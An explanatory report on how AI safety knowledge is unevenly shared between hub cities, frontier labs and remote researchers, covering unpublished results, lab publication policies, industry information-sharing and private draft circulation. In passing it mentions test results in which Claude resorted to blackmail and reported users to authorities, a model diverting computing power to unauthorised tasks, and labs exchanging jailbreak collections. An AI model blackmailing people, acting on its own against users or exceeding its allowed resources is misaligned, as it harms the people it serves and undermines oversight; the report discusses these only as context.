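# Information gaps between AI safety hubs and remote researchers

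## Who holds which information in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers never intended. Some researchers test what new models can do, some try to understand how models work internally, and others design training methods and safeguards. Many work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest work for non-profits, universities and government institutes, or alone on grants and savings.

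Much of what AI safety researchers know about each other's work never appears in a paper, or appears months late. They share it in offices, at conferences and in invitation-only documents. Because so many of them live around San Francisco Bay or in London, a researcher who lives elsewhere can miss much of it. How much is unknown, since no published study appears to compare what the two groups know. The available evidence is testimony from people in the field, a few rough counts, and research on other sciences.

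### Where the researchers work

In AI safety, a hub is a city or shared office where many researchers work near one another. *There should be more AI safety hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with honourable mentions for Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. Some of these cities have shared offices for these researchers, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where people share ideas, do research and find mentors, according to *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*. The list of cities is plausible, but it is an impression, and nobody seems to have published a headcount of researchers by city.

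Job adverts are the nearest substitute. One reply to the forum question *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* counted vacancies by city on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Of the 112 vacancies in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco and 16 in London, or 69% between them. The other 35 covered the rest of the world and remote jobs. The count is undated, probably some years old, and measures vacancies rather than people, so it supports a claim of "most" but little more.

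The labs are large and sit in the same places. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and more than a million square feet of offices in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Few of those staff work on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from the same month, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but declined to give their own figures. They may well be right, since a search of public profiles misses people who don't have one. But Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows and people who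 had reported bugs for a reward, so the estimate could instead be too high.

Most of the jobs the field advertises are nevertheless outside the labs. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) sorted three years of adverts from the 80,000 Hours board, up to March 2026. Six AI companies had placed 645 of them, under a fifth, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had placed 215. Employers fill many posts without advertising, so this isn't a census either. There may be one soon, because MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, paid a contractor to map the field's organisations and headcounts in spring 2026. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), explain why the work is hard. The mapping found one man in a senior position at four organisations and missed contractors, including the writer.

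### What there is to know

The information at issue comes in six kinds, and they behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

Research teams hold some finished results that they have not yet published. They have run the experiment and believe the answer, but the write-up is waiting for a company's approval or for somebody to find a free week. Failed attempts also mostly stay with the people who made them. A method that did nothing after two months of work rarely gets a paper, though a short warning about it could save the next person those two months.

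Plans are harder to find out, because they exist only in people's heads and internal documents until someone acts on them. Safe Superintelligence, run by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, it has raised $3 billion in two years and has roughly 50 employees, but the contractor could find no public output beyond a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants.

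Even finding out who is working on what can be difficult. After weeks of paid searching, the same contractor was surprised to discover Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 staff and a budget of probably more than $20 million a year. The contractor's notes also describe scores of websites that look abandoned, though at least one may belong to people who are still working quietly. A remote researcher checking whether anyone else has started on an idea is in a worse position than someone whose job is to map the field.

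Outsiders can see that a topic has become popular without knowing what persuaded the people who made it so. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. He may be right, but Anthropic's leaders may also have had good technical reasons. A student in another country who is deciding whether to spend a year on the topic needs to know which explanation is correct, and can't find that out from a list of published papers.

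The last kind of information is knowledge of unreleased models. Labs use and test their models internally before releasing them, so some employees know what the next public model can do while everyone else is still drawing conclusions from the previous one.

The clearest first-hand account of such knowledge going unpublished concerns hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* was written by a fieldbuilder (someone who works on recruiting and training for the field) who joined a fellowship in January 2026 and expected to find plenty of public writing on which skills employers lacked. Instead, the important insights were either unwritten or in unpublished documents that people shared when they met at conferences. Commercial secrecy plays a small part in hiring, so research results at competing companies probably travel no more freely.

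### Employment, trust and location

Three boundaries separate researchers who have this information from those who don't, and a researcher can be inside one and outside the others. People often describe them as a single gap between "the Bay" and everybody else.

A lab's employees can open internal documents and, in some cases, run experiments on unreleased models, but their contracts bind them to confidentiality. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, it learned that the labs separate safety research from implementation, the job of getting a safety measure into a product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or stating facts. The write-up concludes that implementation "cannot be studied outside frontier labs", and that labs fill these jobs largely from their existing engineers. An outside researcher who publishes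 a safeguard may never learn why a lab's product team dropped it.

Transformer reports that access to the best models also varies within AI companies, and that some employees describe having little more than academics do. Many researchers believe that work on these models requires a job in industry, but such a job may not be enough. The article names no company and gives no numbers, so one can't say how common such limited access is.

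Trust determines who hears frank talk about unfinished work and who receives private drafts, which are documents that the writer shares by invitation before publishing or instead of it. These circles are informal, with no contract or membership list. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his new team, told Transformer that someone he already knows can just message him, whereas with a stranger "now I have to vet you". The interviews by MATS also found that employers prefer a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague to job interviews, credentials and even publications, because senior researchers have so little time to supervise anyone. Both examples concern hiring, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to sharing drafts, since sending a half-finished idea to a stranger is also risky and vetting the stranger also takes time.

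Location means whether a researcher lives in a hub. Living in one helps with the other two, since people in a hub meet each other and the labs recruit there, which is presumably why the three get confused. According to Transformer, it is hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without a handful of close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier lab.

People fairly often have one kind of access to information without another. A lab employee who works from home in another city can read internal documents but misses the conversations over lunch. MATS runs its 12-week programme in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on each mentor's preference, and its mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A fellow who takes part from abroad can therefore gain a trusted contact at a lab without working in a hub.

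People who move to Berkeley can still be shut out of its shared offices. ES and Vaidehi (2022), two members of the local effective altruism community (a charity movement that funds much of the field), wrote a guide for newcomers that covers the two main shared offices of the time. About 140 people had access to Lightcone, and around 40 worked there in a given week. Constellation was harder to enter and had no application form. The guide warns newcomers that an application is unlikely to succeed and that they may never learn why it failed. It withholds both addresses for privacy. Members could bring guests, but this helped only newcomers who already knew a member.

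Access to the Berkeley offices has become easier since 2022, but living in the city still doesn't guarantee it. In a 2025 update posted under the same guide, a reader lists a visiting fellows programme at Constellation and another office, FAR Labs, which takes applications from short-term visitors and long-term members through its website. As far as the reader knew, Lightcone had closed.

### One project, three researchers

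An invented example shows how the boundaries relate to the kinds of information. Maya works on safety at a frontier lab in San Francisco. Tom is an independent researcher with a desk in a shared office in Berkeley. Lucía does similar work from Montevideo and knows nobody in the field. All three want to build a lie detector for language models, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that the model's own information suggests are false.

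Suppose Maya's lab has found that such detectors work on its public model but fail on its unreleased one, and has decided to drop the subject. Suppose also that a non-profit in Tom's building has spent two months trying and failing to fix the detectors with better training data, and now plans a different approach. The last column of the table covers the case where Lucía moves to Berkeley and gets a desk in Tom's office.

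| Information | Maya (lab, San Francisco) | Tom (shared office, Berkeley) | Lucía (remote, no contacts) | What the move gives Lucía |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished result: detectors fail on the new model | Reads the internal write-up | Sees a draft if the lab permits it and an author invites him | Reads the paper, if one appears | Little until an author trusts her |
| Failed attempt: better training data did not help | May hear of it from a friend at the non-profit | Hears of it over lunch | Never learns of it and may repeat it | A great deal |
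| Plans: the lab stops, the non-profit changes course | Knows her lab's plan | Knows the non-profit's plan and guesses at the lab's | Guesses at both from job adverts | The non-profit's plan |
| Who is working on detectors | Knows her own lab and her friends' teams | Knows most of his building and some people beyond it | Knows those who have published | A great deal |
| Reasons the lab lost interest | Heard the argument in a meeting | Hears a second-hand version, perhaps a wrong one | Notices in time that the papers have stopped | The second-hand version |
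| The unreleased model | Can run tests, if her team has access | Has no access | Has no access | Nothing |

The entries are inferences from the testimony above, and nobody has observed three such people side by side. Some would change if the story were slightly different. If the failed attempt had happened inside Maya's lab, for example, her duty of confidentiality would have covered it, and Tom might not have heard about it over lunch. Whether news reaches him depends more on who produced the information than on what kind of information it is. Staff at a non-profit can tell whomever they like about its failures, but news of a lab's failures leaves the company only if someone gives permission or breaks a rule.

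Maya's column shows an optimistic case. If she worked on one of the teams that Transformer heard had little more model access than an academic, she couldn't run the test on the new model either. She might learn the result from a colleague, which Tom can't count on, but she would have to take it on trust.

Moving would help Lucía most with learning about failed attempts and who is working on what, the two kinds of information that most directly affect how much effort is wasted. It wouldn't help with the unreleased model, and she might learn about the lab's finished result only if she earned someone's confidence over months. The least certain assumption in the table is that she would get a desk. If no office admits her, she loses much of what the last column lists and is still paying rent in Berkeley instead of Montevideo. She could also get some of this information without moving. For example,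 a well-connected colleague she met through a remote fellowship could tell her in a video call that the training-data idea had failed.

A job at Maya's lab would give Lucía access to the information in the rows that moving alone would not, but only for that one company. She could get this access while staying in Montevideo, if the lab allowed it. Maya has no more right than Tom to see what a rival lab's unreleased model can do. Once Lucía signed the contract, she could no longer tell Tom what she had learned about the detectors.

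## Why frontier labs leave safety results unpublished

Before Tom and Lucía can read a paper about Maya's finding that lie detectors fail on her lab's new model, the finding has to get through several stages inside the company. It can stop at any of them, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### From experiment to release

This sequence is pieced together from partial accounts by staff at different labs, so any one company may not follow it exactly. Maya's team first describes the result on an internal page, and colleagues stop relying on the detector. The company now has most of what it wanted from the experiment. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a MATS participant, raises the possibility that labs prioritise internal use over publication so heavily that even harmless results wait a long time.

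Then somebody has to decide to write a paper. Colleagues who read an internal page already know the model and the code, but a paper has to explain both, compare the method with alternatives and perhaps repeat the experiment on a model that outsiders can use. If Maya's team has moved on to another problem by then, the result stays unpublished, although nobody chose to keep it secret.

A finished draft goes to internal review. Colleagues check the science, and managers, lawyers or communications staff may also have to agree. They can approve the draft, cut details from it or refuse it. The lab may still hold an approved paper back for a fixed period, called an embargo. It can then release the results as a paper, a blog post or a few paragraphs in a system card, the document describing a new model's tests and risks.

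Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes some of its papers for six months. If, for illustration, drafting takes two months and review takes one, anyone who depends on such a paper waits nine months for it. A remote researcher can't distinguish a paper in the eighth month of that wait from one that a lawyer refused or one that nobody started, though only the first is worth waiting for.

### The reasons, and the evidence for each

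The closed-door post states confidently that frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but its explanations for this are much more tentative. It attributes most unpublished work to ordinary causes such as lack of time, and uses the term "safety hoarding" only for cases where a lab delays important safety research for commercial reasons. In the table, "documented" means that someone with first-hand knowledge has described the reason, often anonymously.

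| Reason | How it could stop Maya's paper | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing costs | The team would lose weeks that it could spend on the next experiment | Documented at Anthropic |
| Result too small for a paper | The detector is a known method, and the finding is a single failure | The writer's conjecture |
| Dual-use risk | The details could help someone build a model that evades detectors | Documented for cyber and biological risks, otherwise mostly conjecture |
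| Commercial advantage | Rivals would save the months that Maya's team spent | Documented for AI research at Google DeepMind, conjecture for safety research in particular |
| Bad publicity | Newspapers would report that the lab can't tell when its model lies | Documented at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Dual-use research improves safety but also helps attackers or makes AI systems more capable. Companies withhold some material on these grounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from an industry body to which the main labs belong, describes plans to share tools that are too sensitive for public release. In other research, safety is harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made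 commercial chatbots possible. A reader of the closed-door post adds that much of the labs' safety research concerns scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check, and that this also makes models more useful. A lab could withhold such work out of caution, self-interest or both, and outsiders could not tell which from the lack of publication.

The post's commercial theories are its most speculative. A lab might want customers to believe that it is the only safe supplier, or want a head start on rivals if regulation tightens. It might also withhold a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why its own products lack it. The best evidence comes from another industry. For a 2025 study that the post describes, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at self-driving car companies and found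 that the companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data. But those companies, unlike AI companies, must demonstrate safety before they can put cars on the road, so their safety data is close to being the product.

One reader of the post disputes the commercial motive for catastrophic risks. A business choosing an AI supplier would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that reduces the risk. The writer replies that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap, since a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse. That seems right for some research, including lie detectors, which a bank would presumably want. It is less convincing for abstract work on systems that don't exist yet, which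 probably goes unpublished more because of the effort of writing it up.

The labs that publish most can also get bad press for it. Anthropic released test results in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail in some scenarios and reported users' apparent wrongdoing to the authorities in others. According to another of the post's readers, many news articles then vilified Claude, and the company suffered for being open. Others in the thread argued about whether the coverage was fair. Whether or not it was, a lawyer at a rival lab might conclude that publishing such results is risky.

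### What staff have said about each company

Accounts conflict on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who left the company in 2025, wrote that July that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Willison (2025) notes that French-Owen had spent just over a year at OpenAI, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, so he can't have seen all of it. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad).

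Both could be right. If most of OpenAI's safety work concerns practical risks, the company could publish nearly all of its small output on existential risk and still leave most of its safety work unpublished. Steven Adler, a former employee, contradicts Gao more directly. He says he faced pushback on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao has conceded that he is unusually willing to ignore such pressure and that an average colleague might report something different.

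The closed-door post cites two more former OpenAI employees anonymously. One, a policy researcher, said that approval to publish had come to require more steps over the years, and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. The other said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. If the policy researcher is right, failed attempts are especially unlikely to be published, since they are almost by definition problems without solutions.

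The main source on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*).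 The embargo isn't specific to safety, and the number of safety papers it has delayed is unknown.

Publication counts only loosely fit the scientists' account. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found some evidence that public research fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. It suggests competition and DeepMind's move from pure research to building Google's Gemini models as causes. Over the whole period, though, Google and DeepMind, where the embargo is best documented, together published about 969 papers, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. These counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions.

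Anthropic's staff gave the most favorable accounts. According to the closed-door post, a prominent member of the company's technical staff told its author in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher there said people were "generally very free to publish things", but teams "do some calculus" about whether a result is useful enough to justify the work of publishing it.

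These accounts don't support ranking the three companies. Both Anthropic witnesses worked there when they spoke, while much of the criticism of OpenAI and DeepMind comes from people who had left and had less to lose. Current staff elsewhere may feel less free to speak. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered DeepMind researchers who wanted their non-disclosure agreements to let them discuss those risks in public.

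### Outside evaluators and promises of openness

In 2026 the argument over publication spread to the labs' external evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened.

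Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

Labs and evaluators can come into conflict because the facts needed to explain a risk may be ones the lab regards as trade secrets. The clearest case is model architecture, the internal design of an AI system. Some designs could make a model's reasoning much harder for people to monitor, so a safety researcher would want to know whether a lab had adopted one. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems but excluded architectures because of the risk of leaks. Hindustan Times' *The signal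 chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings from a similar pilot.

Public commitments have been weak. On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a call in Paris for developers to report known risks and for non-sensitive test results to go into a public directory. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's statement gave neither a timetable nor penalties. The companies would also presumably have a large say in what counts as sensitive.

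Legal duties to publish may also shrink. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had circulated privately. He says it would stop US states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests or to report incidents. This is a critic's account of a draft, but the bill fits poorly with Anthropic's reputation as the most open of the labs.

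### How unpublished results travel between labs

Unpublished results sometimes spread beyond the company that produced them. According to the former Superalignment-era employee cited in the closed-door post, breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post's writer infers that labs near one another may share research unofficially, and doubts that such news reaches labs in China.

When labs don't publish their results, remote researchers are at a disadvantage. Tom and Lucía can both read a paper from Maya's lab the day it is published, but only Tom has much chance of hearing about an unpublished result second-hand. A company that withholds a result to keep it from competitors may therefore hide it more effectively from remote researchers, because the competitors employ people who know its staff.

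The claim about informal spread rests on one unnamed person, but the movement of staff makes it plausible. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, of people in research and advanced engineering jobs. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Contracts forbid people like these to take documents with them, but they still remember which ideas failed. Since DeepMind is based in Britain, some of this knowledge probably crosses the Atlantic, spreading through a group of companies as much as through a city.

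The companies act as if this kind of leakage happens. Measures under discussion for outside evaluators include having lab employees watch them work and barring anyone placed inside one lab from working at another at the same time.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a strong reason to tell outsiders less. If enough of them do, Tom will lose much of his advantage over Lucía, but she will be no better informed.

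### What co-authorship shows

Working on a joint paper is an authorised way for an outsider to see a lab's results early. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, covering 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and adding others from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the selection against four expert reading lists.

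In the map of individuals, a line joins each pair of people who wrote a paper together. A paper with *n* authors gives each line a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so the pair on a two-author paper gets a weight of 1, and each pair on a ten-author paper gets 1/3. This stops papers with long author lists from dominating the map. The weight between two institutions is ln(1 + *a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each. A ten-author paper split five and five has a weight of about 3.3, and one split nine and one has a weight of about 2.3.

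More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. The people who link its parts are mostly those who have listed different employers on different papers. These authors make up less than a tenth of the total but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed sector mid-career.

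Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the set, but they rank well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions. The students conclude that the labs are relatively insular, meaning that lab researchers write much of their work with their own colleagues.

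Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 to 500. Lab staff mentor for some of these programmes, so leaving out their joint papers could make the labs look much more closed than they are. Fellows may also list the university where they are studying, which would credit it with work done elsewhere. Another reader complained that the selection reflected what a few people regard as the canon. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and said they planned to run one, but they feared that choosing papers by keyword would introduce a different bias.

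The finding has some support from a much larger sample. Strauss and colleagues mention "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the five companies and six universities in their collection, but they give no figure, and their papers cover generative AI in general. Both studies count only published work, so they miss outsiders who helped with projects that a lab later shelved. The labs are probably more closed than universities, but nobody has measured by how much.

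### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The labs do have a formal way to share some of what they don't publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* states that sharing is "restricted to FMF member firms".

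Much of this secrecy is easy to defend. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and publishing a working jailbreak would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Outsiders also benefit if the products they use become safer. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with concrete security improvements at member firms, though it describes none in enough detail for an outsider to check.

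Members still gain much more from the agreement than everyone else. It permits them to use what is shared for safety research, so a researcher at a member company can build on a competitor's warning that an independent researcher never sees. The agreement may also make members less likely to publish. A lab that has told its main competitors about a danger can feel that it has done its duty, and by not publishing it avoids bad press and the work of writing a paper. Labs have this incentive, but there is no evidence that any has acted on it.

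Membership also has commercial value. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that trained cheaper models on the output of American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Sharing this information has a security benefit, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the members' profits.

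The agreement leaves out plenty of safety research. The closed-door post said in 2025 that it didn't appear to cover solutions, such as techniques for keeping an autonomous model under control. The February 2026 update lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members had shared, so members may now share more than the original wording covered. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier AI companies first and is exploring arrangements with governments. It also hopes to distribute some sensitive tools more widely, but it hasn't announced a way for independent researchers to apply for them.

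Maya's lab could use the agreement to warn the other five members that the lie detectors had failed, if it counted that failure as a weakness in a safeguard. Tom, in Berkeley, would have no more right to see the warning than Lucía, in Montevideo.

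## Private drafts and who is invited to read them

Lucía can't get a lab's confidential warnings, and neither can Tom, but an author who trusts Tom can still send him a draft.

In January 2019 Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, a public forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, posted a question there titled *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*. His impression was that the AI safety drafts he was invited to read often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research. Some comments only corrected typos, but many were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public. He saw only the drafts he was invited to read, but if the true ratio was even three to one, most of the written discussion he described was out of public view.

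### How a draft circulates

Suppose the non-profit in Tom's building writes up its failed attempt to fix lie detectors with better training data. The details are invented, but the steps are based on habits people described in reply to Wei Dai.

The lead researcher writes eight pages in a Google Doc and sends the link to two colleagues for a sanity check. She fixes what they find and then adds a dozen readers, perhaps in batches, so that different people can check different parts. She includes Tom because she knows his work, but not Lucía, who doesn't know the document exists. The researcher may lose out too. If Lucía has already tried the same fix on another model, her result could be the most useful comment on the draft, but nobody knows to ask her for it.

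The readers then leave margin comments on particular lines. One reader doubts that the failure would recur in a larger model. Another mentions a friend who got the opposite result, and that comment may be the only written record of it.

When the author revises, the objections she accepts improve the text, but readers of the final version see neither what was wrong before nor the objections she rejected. Wei Dai said comments go unused because the author disagrees with them or has no room for them. Disagreement is the more worrying reason for an outsider like Lucía, who can't tell from a finished article whether nobody challenged the main claim or three specialists disputed it and failed to persuade the author.

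Finally, the author publishes the draft or abandons it. If she publishes, Lucía gets the conclusions without the discussion in the margin comments. If she abandons it, about fifteen people know that the fix failed, and Lucía may spend two months finding out for herself. A published version may thank its readers by name, which is sometimes the only public record of who took part. One researcher concluded from the names in the acknowledgements of an AI strategy article that its authors weren't connected to the private discussions of the subject.

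Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a button for publishing the comments along with the text. Such a button would solve only part of the problem, since people would presumably write more guardedly if they knew their comments might become public.

### The case for drafting in private

Raemon agreed that hidden comments waste a lot of potential, but he and several others who answered Wei Dai defended sharing drafts privately. Thrasymachus, who made the fullest case, argued that an author usually knows who is likely to improve a piece, so showing it to everybody lowers the average quality of the feedback. Thrasymachus added that sending someone a draft implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, which authors don't owe to every stranger who comments on a post, and that this promise makes good critics more willing to help.

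Authors also want the freedom to be wrong. Thrasymachus preferred to have embarrassing mistakes caught before they entered the permanent record, in a community where people had inferred serious faults from a speaker's offhand remarks. Commenters have similar worries. Lukas_Gloor said that polishing a comment for the public took him three to five times as long, which often left him with no motivation to comment. If that is common, less is lost than Wei Dai feared, because many of the comments on private drafts would never have appeared on a forum.

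Habryka, who also worked on LessWrong, suggested that distrust between any two participants limits how collaborative a discussion can be. If so, collaboration would be harder in larger groups. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, so a public thread is far more likely than a small group to include two people who distrust each other.

Employees may have to choose between speaking privately and saying nothing. ESRogs, another respondent, thought that people representing an organisation avoid going on the record with half-formed thoughts. Some evidence comes from a later project, whose organisers invited staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and several non-profits and funders to discussions that would make their positions public. Most of those contacted were very interested, but many later said their organisations wouldn't approve it.

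Private exchanges can also be much faster. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a discussion from about the same time as Wei Dai's question, Rohin Shah described moving a technical disagreement with someone from forum comments to private messages. He estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster. He also thought the messages would have been unusually bad for newcomers, and wasn't sure he would understand them two months later, so he posted a summary. Another participant wanted people to publish such transcripts anyway, because outsiders could follow the reasoning and spot errors that both sides had made. Shah's summary was probably more useful to most readers, but one of the two had to find time to write it, and a summary, like a revised draft, can leave out a losing argument.

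Thrasymachus saw this as a sensible division of labour. A small group refines early work while little is at stake, and authors then publish, which shows everyone else that they will risk their reputations on the result. Remote researchers benefit too, since someone like Lucía has no time to read everybody's first drafts. *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's long report on how advanced AI might develop, began as a collection of Google Docs and is one success. But it is weak evidence that the system works overall, because outsiders can name only the drafts that were eventually published.

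*Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) argues the opposite, that public conversations benefit third parties and people should take this into account. It quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that corresponding with one person takes as much effort as addressing thousands. Gloor's estimate contradicts him. A public comment that takes four times as long to write may still be worth the effort if a few strangers learn from it, but the commenter does all the extra work and the strangers get most of the benefit. Appeals to post more in public are therefore unlikely to change much.

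### Earning an invitation

Thrasymachus thought the system's biggest weakness was that people who would contribute to a circle of readers might never get into one. His solution was for members to watch for good outsiders. If Alice sees Bob make good remarks in public, she is more likely to send him her next draft, or to say yes when he asks her to read his.

One respondent got access to a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only by finding out about them accidentally and asking. The respondent found it stressful to be included and worried that a dumb comment would mean no more invitations. There was also pressure to make a good first impression on people who never took part in public forums. Although privacy let the author make mistakes, it left this reader feeling less free to do so. Shah said he had felt something similar, though not strongly or often, and another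 participant knew of one other case. These are only a few cases, but people who never hear about a draft can't report being left out.

Another reply disputed that watching for outsiders works, because people could repost their private comments and look out for newcomers but generally do neither. The reply included no data, but *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* gives it some support. At a retreat for alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), the vast majority posted and commented on the two forums rarely or never. Bob might write something excellent and hear nothing back. But many of these researchers did read some of the posts, so Alice could notice Bob without replying to him. A participant who was "basically thinking alone" said they would value more discussion, but wasn't surprised that people with access to retreats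 posted so little.

Bob may also find it harder to get noticed on the Alignment Forum if his approach differs from its audience's, however good his work is. Shah thought this audience favoured an approach he didn't share, which focused on extremely superintelligent systems and described their goals with explicit mathematical functions. He saw this in the votes, the choice of topics and the replies. The forum also restricts who can post. One researcher found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum.

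Even so, writing good public comments is probably the best option for someone in Lucía's position, since it requires only time. Tom can do the same and also ask the author about her draft when he sees her in the kitchen.

### Trusting documents one has not read

Private drafts can influence people who never see them. In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, CarlaZoeC complained that members of the effective altruism movement trusted that "secret google documents" circulating among its leaders contained the information that justified its priorities. One reader replied that people did make remarks about secret documents, but doubted that they really trusted the process. Another had heard a fair number of comments suggesting that they did, mostly about very large documents on AI safety and strategy that supposedly existed inside OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research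 Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The first reader then conceded that people relied too much on MIRI's unseen reasoning, but had noticed nothing similar with OpenAI.

Some deference is reasonable. The second reader gave a bit more weight to a person's forecast of when advanced AI would arrive after hearing that the person had written 200 pages about it. Writing that much suggests the person thought hard about the question, which makes them more likely to be right. But an outsider who knows only that the document exists can't check it for mistakes. The same reader thought that people with no independent reason to trust the writers would, mostly rightly, give such documents less weight.

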